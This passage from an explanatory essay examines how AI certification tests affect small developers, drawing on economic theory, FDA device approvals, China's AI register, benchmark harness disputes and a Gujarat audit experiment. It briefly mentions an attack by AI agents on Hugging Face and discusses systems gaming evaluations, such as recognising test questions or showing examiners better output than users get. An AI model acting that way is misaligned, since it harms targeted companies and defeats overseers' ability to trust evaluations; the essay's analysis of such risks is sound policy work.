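| A later year with one full examination and no other changes | $40,000 (0.07%) | $40,000 (6.7%) |

Investors might lend the newcomer enough for the first year, but no company can spend 40% of its revenue on tests indefinitely. If developers can spend at most 5% of revenue on tests, a company that follows the full release schedule needs 80,000 subscribers, while one that takes a single examination a year needs about 13,300. A market of 1.2 million subscribers could support 15 equal-sized developers on the full schedule, or 90 that each take one examination a year.

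The newcomer can therefore save most of the money by releasing its changes together once a year, but patients would then wait months for improvements. Developer B, by contrast, can update its database every day without a new test if the examiner has approved its procedure for correcting doses. The rules on retesting may determine which approaches a small company can afford.

Failing by chance also does more harm to a small company. With a strict pass mark of 916 out of 1,000, a service with a true rate of 92% passes only 70% of the time, so its developer pays for about 1.4 examinations per certificate on average. Developer A can keep selling its other products while it waits for a retake, but the newcomer may have no other products to sell.

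### What an unknown developer gains

A certificate also helps a newcomer more than an established developer. Suppose a hospital believes that half of all unknown medicines services have a true rate of 92% and the other half 88%. With a pass mark of 900, the better ones pass 99% of the time and the worse ones 2.7%, so after a pass the hospital can be about 97% sure that the service is one of the better ones. The hospital learns much less from Developer A's certificate if its pharmacists have already used A's service for years.

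Without a public certification test, each hospital might require its own. If 50 hospitals each ran a $40,000 test, the total cost would be $2 million, and a new developer would probably lose many of those customers before testing began. A single test accepted by all 50 would cost a fiftieth as much. The saving disappears if hospitals require the certificate but still run their own tests.

### Two theories of minimum standards

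Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, studied whether minimum standards help in markets where sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers don't. He found that quality generally deteriorates in such markets, and that a minimum standard helps in some of them.

Suppose four medicines services have equal numbers of patients. They are worth $40, $60, $80 and $100 a year to each patient, and cost $30, $45, $62 and $88 per patient to run. Patients can't tell the services apart, so they will pay only the average value of those on sale. At first the average is $70, and the best service leaves because that doesn't cover its $88 cost. The average then falls to $60, so the service that costs $62 leaves too. The two worst services remain and charge $50.

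| Rule | Services that stay, by value | Price | Total value minus total cost, with one patient each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | $40, $60 | $50 | $25 |
| Compulsory minimum of $60 | $60, $80 | $70 | $33 |
| Compulsory minimum of $80 | $80, $100 | $90 | $30 |
| Compulsory minimum of $100 | $100 | $100 | $12 |
| Voluntary certificate at $80 | All four | $90 certified, $50 uncertified | $55 |

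A moderate minimum standard here removes the worst service, which raises the price enough to bring back a better one, so the number of services doesn't fall. A very high minimum leaves a single seller. The voluntary certificate does best because patients who want a cheap service can still have one. According to Healthcare Economist, a blog that summarises Leland's paper, Leland accepted that certification would probably be better than compulsory licensing. That conclusion is harder to accept for medicines, where patients may not realise how dangerous an uncertified one is.

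The example also assumes that testing is free. If a certificate cost $10 per patient, the best service would cost $98 per patient to provide but could charge only $90, so it would leave the market again.

Leland's result depends on better services costing more to provide. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that if suppliers' opportunity costs fall as quality rises, quality need not be too low and licensing is not always desirable. Costs could follow this pattern in AI if the companies with the best models can also offer a medicines service most cheaply.

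Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, reached a more favourable conclusion using a different model. In it, buyers can see quality, and sellers choose how much of it to offer. Better quality requires a larger fixed investment. Sellers prefer to offer different qualities, because two similar products have to compete on price. A minimum standard forces the low-quality seller to improve. The high-quality seller, which already met the standard, then improves as well to stay distinct from its rival. But it doesn't restore the whole gap, so competition becomes fiercer and prices fall relative to quality. Every buyer is better off, and some people who previously bought nothing now buy.

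Buyers in Ronnen's model already know the quality of each product, so a certificate would give them no new information. Only the compulsory minimum quality has an effect. It works by keeping the sellers in competition, so it would fail if it were strict enough to drive out the cheaper seller. The fixed costs in the model are those of making a better product. Proving quality to an examiner would be an extra cost, and that cost could drive out the cheaper seller.

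The effect of a minimum standard also depends on how firms compete. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) models firms that compete over how much they sell instead of over price, and finds that even a mild standard reduces total welfare. Pezzino extended this kind of model to three firms. The standard raised average quality but reduced domestic welfare when all the firms were domestic, although the entry of foreign firms could reverse the effect. Price competition seems to describe software better when a company can serve one more user at little cost. Competition over quantity may fit better when companies have to reserve scarce computing capacity in advance. The theory therefore doesn't predict a single effect on the number of AI developers.

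### Evidence from medical devices

Medical device approval in the United States provides better evidence of how the cost of certification affects the number of developers than any AI certification scheme so far. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved devices for decades, and researchers can see which companies entered the market.

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2016) finds that the first company to offer a new kind of high-risk medical device waits 34%, or 7.2 months, longer for approval than those that follow. This implies a wait of about 28 months for the first company and 21 for later ones. She roughly estimates that the delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

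The novelty of the technology explains little of the delay. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives an example from an earlier version of the study. The FDA first approved implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, in 1983. From 1998, it put some modified models in a new product category. Approval of these models also took longer, even though its reviewers had years of experience with defibrillators.

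Published guidelines on how the FDA would assess a device shortened approval times. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* calls the reduction meaningful. *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, Smith School of Business' account of a conference presentation of the research, puts it at about 40%, or 6.1 months, across nine types of device. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, which fits the idea that companies with little money can least afford to wait.

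This suggests that publishing a test for AI systems can help newcomers, because they know what evidence to collect before they apply, though it may help those with familiar designs most. If the medicines examiner wrote its instructions after certifying ten language models, the first company to submit a database might still have to wait while the examiner worked out how to assess it.

Relaxing the requirements had a much larger effect on entry. The draft paper *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) studied what happened when the FDA moved types of medical device to a lower risk class. Getting a high-risk device approved requires clinical trials and costs $75 million on average, compared with $24 million for a moderate-risk device. After a type moved from the high to the moderate class, the number of companies entering the FDA-regulated market for the first time with that type rose tenfold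 relative to types that hadn't moved. Entry by companies that already sold other devices rose fourfold. Innovation increased most among small and inexperienced firms, and serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not rise significantly.

Rogers tested the argument that regulation encourages entry by giving the public confidence in lesser-known firms. If that benefit existed here, lower costs outweighed it. But the FDA chose which device types to move to the cheaper route after seeing how safe they were, and a company may find it easier to enter when doctors already trust a type of device. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of removing tests from a new technology. The cheaper route also requires a manufacturer to show that its device is similar to one already on the market, so more companies may enter that way, but with more similar products.

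Meeting the requirements for certification can be a greater burden than paying the examiner's fee. According to *Do Regulatory Changes Seriously Affect the Medical Devices Industry?*, a conformity assessment in the Czech Republic cost between 150,000 and 600,000 koruna (roughly $7,000 to $28,000) under the European Union's old rules. Medical device manufacturers also struggled to supply the required clinical data. The study concludes that stricter rules may hinder innovation in small and medium-sized firms while stimulating it in large ones.

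### China's register

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing that China's standard supports, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's official notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a separate local registration for applications that directly call an already filed model.

ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) notes that these numbers match neither the number of models nor the number of companies, since one company can file several services.

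The register has grown faster since the standard took effect on 1 November 2025. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 446 new filings for 2025 and a total of 748 at the end of that year. New filings averaged about 37 a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. The assessment evidently hasn't stopped companies from entering in large numbers, but demand for AI also grew, and more companies might have entered without the assessment. The standard also builds on technical requirements from February 2024, so its start date doesn't separate a period with tests from one without.

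The local route has grown even faster, from 435 applications at the end of 2025 to 955. It probably helps small companies, which can build on a filed model without taking it through the national process themselves. But it can add hundreds of providers to the register without adding any new models.

The Cyberspace Administration of China lists the services that succeeded, but its notice omits how many providers failed or withdrew, what they spent and how long they waited. The published total would be the same whether 1,300 services had applied, which would make the process look like a formality, or 5,000, which would make it look like a serious barrier.

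### The price of an investigation

A much-quoted figure for the cost of independent scrutiny comes from METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack.

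The cost of investigating an incident is a poor guide to the price of a certificate. Investigators must reconstruct one incident, often from a huge volume of records, without knowing in advance which questions matter, and they can reuse little of the work for another company. A certification test uses questions and a marking scheme written beforehand, so the examiner can spread their cost over every developer that enters. Even if a service that answers questions about medicines charged ten cents an answer, 1,000 answers would cost $100, and most of the examination fee would pay for people's time. Tests in which agents work for hours on each task would cost far more, but the examiner could still set the budget beforehand.

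The $400,000 leaves out staff and presumably overstates what OpenAI gave up, since supplying its own model costs OpenAI less than customers pay. A small developer that rents its model from a supplier would have to pay the customer price. If a law required such an inquiry after every serious incident, a single week of serious incidents could bankrupt that developer.

### Exempting smaller firms

Illinois's SB 315 addresses the burden on smaller firms by exempting them based on revenue. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), lists Illinois among the states whose frameworks for the most advanced AI models drew on California's SB 53. The report also lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

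Revenue is easy to check and tracks a company's ability to pay, but it tracks danger less well. A wrong dose from the newcomer's service is as harmful to a patient as one from Developer A's, although Developer A's service would reach more patients. A company can also give away a powerful model and earn almost nothing from it.

A sharp revenue threshold for exemption can discourage companies from growing past it. Suppose the medicines law exempted every company with revenue below $5 million, and certification cost $240,000 a year. A company that grew from $4.9 million to $5.1 million would take in another $200,000 but spend $240,000 on certification, so it might prefer to stay below the threshold. A fee that rose gradually with revenue would avoid this jump, as long as larger companies or the public covered the rest of the examiner's costs.

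An exempt company also has no certificate to show a cautious hospital. Exempt companies should be allowed to take the examination voluntarily, because they gain the most from proving their quality.

### Companies that help write the rules

China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration issued a standard that lists 41 organisations as drafters, 23 of them companies. The companies include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, all of which offer AI models. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic backed California's auditor laws.

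An innocent explanation for including model developers on the drafting committee is that they know how models fail and which checks are practical. A committee without them could easily demand something impossible. The Chinese drafters also include universities, state laboratories, a research institute of the police ministry and younger AI companies such as MiniMax, whose interests differ. Some clauses, such as the requirement to get people's consent before training on their personal information, would heavily burden the largest companies.

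Companies may also support rules that they can afford and their competitors can't. Leland concluded that an industry that sets its own minimum quality standard will probably set it too high, because excluding some sellers lets the rest charge more. The same requirement can both improve safety and exclude small developers. For example, inspecting 4,000 items of training data by hand is a reasonable way to estimate how much of the data is harmful, but it costs a start-up as much as it costs Baidu.

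Minutes and successive drafts would be more informative than a list of drafters, which doesn't show who proposed which clause. They would be especially useful if they showed companies opposing a cheaper check that finds the same faults. If the companies contributed mainly expertise, specialists with nothing to sell should arrive at similar requirements, and systems that meet the expensive clauses should turn out safer than those that don't. If the companies were protecting their position, the clauses would tend to match what they already did, and outsiders with equally safe systems would fail more often or wait longer. Regulators could help check this by publishing how long each application took and why any failed. Lobbying for California's laws is even weaker evidence that companies were protecting their position, since those laws don't require any developer to buy an audit.

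### Who certifies an adapted copy

Some developers release a model's parameters for anyone to download, which lets small companies build services with models they could not have trained themselves. Suppose Developer A released its certified model and 100 companies adapted it, one for children's medicines and another for a hospital's own prescribing rules. Developer A can't test changes it doesn't know about. If each company had to pay $40,000 for a full examination, the total would be $4 million. Shorter tests at $8,000 each would reduce the total to $800,000 but would reliably catch only large drops in quality.

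Under the Chinese standard, the service provider is whoever offers generative AI to the public through an interface. By this definition, the provider is probably the company that runs the adapted copy. But publishing a model's parameters may not count as offering a service, and a hospital that adapts a copy for its own staff may not be serving the public. The local registration route covers applications that directly call a filed model. The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice doesn't mention copies that someone has trained further, so such a copy might count as the filed model or as a new one.

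An examiner could let a developer who adapts a certified model rely on the original certificate for whatever was left unchanged, and test the rest. This works if the developer only added a database, but it works badly after further training. Training can alter the model's answers on subjects the developer never meant to touch, so the developer would have no clear list of what was unchanged. The developer could also have removed the original safeguards on purpose.

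Either way, the examiner would need to know which copies exist. If it later found that the original model had learned a wrong dose for children, it could suspend Developer A's certificate the same day, but a clinic running an unregistered copy might never hear about it.

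## Test designs that set a minimum without prescribing a method

The design of a certification test affects how much freedom developers keep, though an examiner can't remove the cost of certification or stop developers from preparing for it. The examiner must decide what to measure, how to keep the questions fresh, under what conditions to run each system, what to publish, whether to accept other evidence, and who may set the test.

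### Where to measure the outcome

An outcome standard leaves the method open only if the examiner measures something that every kind of system produces. China's standard scores a model's outputs before anyone corrects them. The medicines examiner could instead score the answer that reaches the patient, and so count the corrections made by Developer C's pharmacist. The certificate would also be stronger, because it would describe the answers patients get.

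A test can set a minimum without prescribing a method only if someone can measure the outcome. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, points out that there are still no operational standards for what makes an AI system unbiased, explainable or robust. Its example is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Under this standard, a company is told to adopt and document objectives such as fairness, but it decides for itself what fairness requires. A company could follow the standard carefully without reaching any particular level of fairness.

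Other outcomes are measurable but too rare for a test to detect. In the early nineteenth century, steam boilers on riverboats sometimes exploded. In 1836 the private Franklin Institute developed standards for the boilers' design, materials, construction and maintenance. A rule that boilers must not explode would have left builders more freedom, but an inspector could not have confirmed compliance from a short inspection.

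Fatal doses pose the same problem, since even a perfect score on 1,000 questions can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%. The examiner could require every service to include software that blocks any dose above the official maximum, but that would dictate part of every developer's design. A looser rule would require each developer to show, with whatever evidence it has, that its service can't recommend such a dose. Developer B could check every entry in its database, while Developer A would probably add the blocking software.

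### A public specification and secret questions

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes running AI tests more like university entrance examinations. The examiners keep the questions secret until the test begins. Beforehand they publish a hash, a short digital fingerprint computed from the questions and answers, which would no longer match if anyone altered a question later. In each round the examiners replace a fixed share of the questions. They can release the old ones for research but never reuse a published question for scoring.

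A pass is better evidence when the questions are secret, because the system can't have memorised the answers. Wohnig and colleagues cite an audit in which GPT-4 worked out hidden answers from MMLU, a public test, in 57% of cases, well above chance. In the effort model, fresh questions also made general work more worthwhile than preparing for the test.

The specification should still be public, so that newcomers know what the test will cover, how the examiner will mark it and what a typical question looks like. Ideally it should also be free. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that the standards body ISO had produced by summer 2022, and the licence forbade them to share the documents. In March 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that the public must have free access to European standards that EU law cites as a way to show compliance.

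New questions may be harder than the old ones. With a pass mark of 916 out of 1,000, a service that acceptably answers 92% of questions like last year's has a 70% chance of passing. If this year's questions are harder and it acceptably answers only 90% of them, its chance falls to about 5%. The examiner can reduce this problem by including some of next year's questions, unscored, in this year's test to measure their difficulty.

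The way an examiner selects questions can favour one developer. Wohnig and colleagues criticise the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, for keeping only questions that five chosen models had failed. This puts those models at a disadvantage against any newcomer. Suppose the medicines examiner writes 2,000 draft questions, and Developers A and B would each get 90% of them right, with independent errors. The examiner tries the drafts on A's model and discards half of the questions it gets right as too easy. A then gets 900 of the remaining 1,100 right, or 82%, while B still gets about 90%. Pharmacists should therefore judge the difficulty, or the examiner should try the drafts on several very different systems. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent this kind of bias, or the bias from a format that suits one approach.

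Wohnig and colleagues also want every model to run in the same sealed, monitored software environment. Developer A could submit a copy of its model, but Developer C's service includes a pharmacist, so the examiner can admit C only if C's staff see the questions. In that case, all the services should take the test at about the same time, and the examiner should never reuse the questions.

### Common or developer-chosen test conditions

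ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games that come without instructions, so a system has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results with two harnesses. One is the same for every company's model and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses context management designed by OpenAI, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

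| Reasoning effort | Common harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected performance more than reasoning effort did. The model did far better with OpenAI's context management and no extra reasoning than with the common harness at maximum effort. The best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run with the common harness.

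OpenAI had already complained about the test conditions in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize later found the same kind of effect in its own runs.

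ARC Prize defends the common harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and because a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with it. Those are good reasons to use it for research. But if a certificate required 80%, GPT-6 Astra would fail with the common harness and pass with OpenAI's, and the result with OpenAI's harness is more useful to a customer who buys the model with OpenAI's context management.

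A medicines certificate should therefore apply to the service as the developer sells it. Common conditions would exclude C and might handicap any system whose tools the examiner hadn't anticipated. But if developers choose the conditions, they might submit something better than what patients get. Developer A could have its model draft 20 answers to each examination question and submit the best, but give patients the first draft. The examiner can prevent this by buying ordinary accounts and asking the questions as a customer.

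An examiner testing for a dangerous ability should use the strongest conditions that an attacker could plausibly arrange, because an attacker could build better tools than the company's app provides.

### Publishing a pass or a fail without the score

If an examiner publishes scores, newspapers and buyers can use them to rank the certified systems. In the effort model, when the style of question was known, developers put more work into preparation under a ranking than under a pass mark. If scores are not published, a developer with an unusual approach can stop improving its score once it is safely above the pass mark and work on something else.

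Published scores can also mislead when people compare results from different conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely shared comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the common harness, on which Astra had scored 62.7%. ARC Prize reports the two conditions separately, but TNW had printed the comparison without explaining the difference.

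If the scores are hidden, a hospital can't tell whether a certified service barely passed or answered every question correctly, and it may not learn that a service is weak on children's doses. Wohnig and colleagues instead recommend publishing scores for each subject and percentile ranks. The medicines examiner could compromise by awarding separate passes for adults' and children's medicines. A company that deals only with children's doses could then earn the certificate it needs without competing against general services.

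Developers will advertise their scores if they know them. The examiner could certify developers on the condition that they don't publish their scores, or tell those that pass only that they passed. A developer that fails needs to know which subjects to work on, but not which questions it got wrong. The regulator should still keep the full results, because it is unlikely to notice a biased test or a dishonest examiner from a list of passes.

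### A second route to the same certificate

The European Union's AI Act states many of its requirements in general terms, such as that high-risk systems must be accurate and robust. The European Commission can ask European standards bodies to write harmonised standards, which explain in technical detail how to meet those requirements. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

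Companies must still meet the Act's requirements, but they may ignore the standard and prove in another way that their systems comply. Hadfield and Clark explain the presumption but also write that the EU "will require compliance" with industry standards, which overstates the obligation.

Most companies will probably follow the standard, because arguing from the general requirement takes longer and the result is less certain. A voluntary standard can therefore still lead companies towards one approach. According to Hadfield and Clark, most members of the ISO technical committees that write standards work for companies that will use them, and large companies can more easily afford to send staff full-time. A developer with an unusual system may have had no representative on the committee.

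The medicines examiner could offer a second route by accepting a safety case from a developer that thinks the test has misjudged its service. If Developer B failed because the automated marker rejected correct doses in millilitres, its safety case might argue as follows:

1. The service gives acceptable answers to at least 90% of patients' questions.
2. Independent pharmacists marked its 1,000 examination answers by hand and accepted 930.
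3. Two other pharmacists compared every dose in the database with the official reference and corrected the differences.
4. B repeats the comparison whenever the official advice changes.

The assessor then looks for weaknesses, such as a mistake in the official reference or frequent questions from patients about medicines that aren't in the database. If the argument holds up, B gets the same certificate as a service that passed the test. A safety case can also use evidence that a test can't, such as the check of every dose.

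Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that safety cases include measurements taken over time under realistic working conditions, because a system can pass tests of single exchanges and become unsafe during a long conversation. Developer C's case might include the pharmacist's error rate at both the start and the end of a shift.

Safety cases are much harder to compare than test results. One case might rely on a database check and another on months of monitoring, and the assessor has to decide whether both show the same level of safety. A strict assessor might reject a case that a lenient one would accept. If each assessor accepts one unsound case in ten and their mistakes are independent, a developer that can try three assessors has a 27% chance of getting an unsound case through.

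The examiner should hold safety cases to the same minimum as the test, so that the second route doesn't become an easy way around it. The developer should have to identify what the test got wrong and replace only that part of the evidence. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help later applicants and make inconsistent decisions easier to spot. If several developers succeed with the same objection, the examiner should correct the test.

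### Competing test-setters

A government could approve several bodies and let each devise its own test, instead of running one official examination. Hadfield and Clark go further and propose what they call regulatory markets, an idea they first described in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government sets the required outcomes and licenses private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits. Every AI developer must buy the services of one of these regulators, but can choose which one and switch later.

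The government might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. One private regulator might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to detect risky driving, while another might find a better method. Hadfield and Clark hope that the prospect of profit would attract money and talent to regulating AI, where governments lack technical expertise.

A private regulator could still tell developers how to build their systems. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, a bank regulator might prescribe techniques for protecting customers' data, or let the banks propose their own and test them. A developer that dislikes one regulator's methods can look for another regulator, so the market could support several approaches even if each regulator favours one.

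One objection is that developers will choose the certifying body with the easiest test. Suppose five bodies each set a medicines examination with 1,000 questions and a pass mark of 900. As with retakes, a service with a true rate of 88% can raise its chance of passing from 2.7% to about 13% by trying all five. If one body's questions are two percentage points easier than the others', the service has about a 53% chance of passing that body's examination. That body would also attract more customers, so it would have little reason to make its questions harder.

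Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because each would lose its licence if it failed to achieve the outcomes set by the government. This is convincing where the government can measure the outcomes itself. Car accidents, for example, happen often enough for a government to compare the cars under different regulators. The argument is less convincing for rare disasters, where a careless regulator could operate for years before anything went wrong. The government would need to predict and evaluate the behaviour of AI systems to check on the regulators, and Hadfield and Clark say the methods for doing so largely don't exist yet.

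Having several test-setters also makes certificates harder to understand. The Certification Working Group warns that buyers won't be able to compare certificates unless governments set consistent objectives for them. The medicines examiner could let approved bodies write their own questions but give them all the same specification and pass mark. The bodies could also exchange some questions to check that their tests are equally hard. This would reduce the variety of methods that regulatory markets are meant to encourage.

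Developers have more reason to look for a lenient certification body when the certificate is more valuable. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers of certified AI products a rebuttable presumption in lawsuits that they had taken reasonable care, according to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The summary of the final law no longer includes this presumption.

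### The Gujarat audit experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested whether changing how auditors get their work makes them more honest. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which required highly polluting factories to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. Some auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

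The researchers assigned about half of 473 factories at random to a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without telling anyone in advance which ones.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

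Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They found only 7% of factories over the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, whereas the engineers found 59%. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention.

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
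|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from bringing in more honest firms. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those under the old one, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

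Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They think the parts support each other. For example, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and checks would help less if factories could still hire the most lenient auditor. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Better audits could reduce pollution in Gujarat partly because the regulator was willing to punish violations, sometimes by having a factory's electricity cut off.

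The suspicious cluster below the limit was visible only because auditors had to report their measurements, not just the word "compliant". This is a strong reason for a medicines regulator to keep the scores, even if it publishes only passes and fails.

### Conflicts of interest among AI evaluators

In October 2026, Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported similar concerns in California, where AI evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose systems they assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state assembly member, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand, and the article doesn't document any evaluator misreporting a result. In Gujarat, the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones. Nobody has published such a comparison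 for California's evaluators, so the size of the problem is unknown.

AI evaluators depend on companies for access as well as money. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, SB 813 requires the verification organisations it creates to remain independent of the companies they assess. But participation is voluntary, so a company that dislikes an evaluator's report can decline to work with that evaluator again.

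Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the situation to the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The pool resembles the central fund in Gujarat, but it would not be enough if companies could still choose their evaluators.

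In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, and full control over what the evaluators publish. A second group could catch some of the first group's mistakes, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. Many AI tests are also easier to recheck than factory emissions, because a second evaluator can mark the same recorded answers.

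Making audits compulsory would solve part of the access problem. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law.

### The finished medicines examination

With these choices in place, the medicines examination could work as follows:

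1. The examiner publishes the subjects, marking rules and sample questions free of charge, and keeps the real questions secret until after the test.
2. Volunteers play patients with assigned medical details. They ask 1,000 questions in their own words through ordinary customer accounts over four weeks, and give further details only if the service asks for them.
3. Pharmacists mark the answers that reach the volunteers, without knowing which service wrote them. They accept a correct dose in any unit. An unnecessary refusal counts as unacceptable.
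4. A service passes with 916 acceptable answers. Adults' and children's medicines have separate tests and certificates, and the public learns only whether a service has passed.
5. Every developer also submits a short safety case showing that its service can't recommend a dose above the official maximum.
6. A developer that fails may retake the test once a year with fresh questions, or submit a safety case explaining what the test got wrong.
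7. Several approved bodies run the test to the same specification. The examiner assigns one to each developer at random and pays it from a common fund, and a different body marks a random 20% of the answers again.

Developer A could no longer pass just by answering complete questions well. With patients who leave out important facts, its success rate was about 77%, so it would almost certainly fail. If A teaches the model to ask for the missing facts, and the model then answers 90% of those incomplete questions acceptably, its overall success rate becomes about 92% and its chance of passing 70%.

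Developer B no longer loses points for millilitres or for a multiple-choice format that its patients never see, but it still loses points if its software misunderstands vague questions. If its true rate is 93%, it passes 96% of the time. Checking every entry in its database also makes the safety case on maximum doses relatively easy to write.

The pharmacist's corrections count for Developer C. About 36 test questions arrive each day among the real ones, some on busy afternoons, so C can't give them special attention unless it can recognize them.

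Hospitals can no longer use scores to choose the best service, and would need to run their own trials to compare certified services. Some good services will also fail. A service with a true rate of 92% fails three times in ten. A retake raises its chance of passing at least once to 91%, but also raises the chance that a service at exactly 90% passes from about 5% to nearly 10%.

The test will be slower and more expensive than an automated one. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to mark each answer, marking and rechecking one test takes about 100 hours, or twice that for a developer that wants both certificates. The results will also be harder to reproduce, because volunteers phrase their questions differently each time. A developer with an unusual system can't choose an examining body that understands it, and two assessors may disagree about its safety case.

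The examiner also gives up direct control over variety. If A, B and C all took their doses from the same reference book, the examination could certify all three and miss any mistakes that the book shared with the marking rules.
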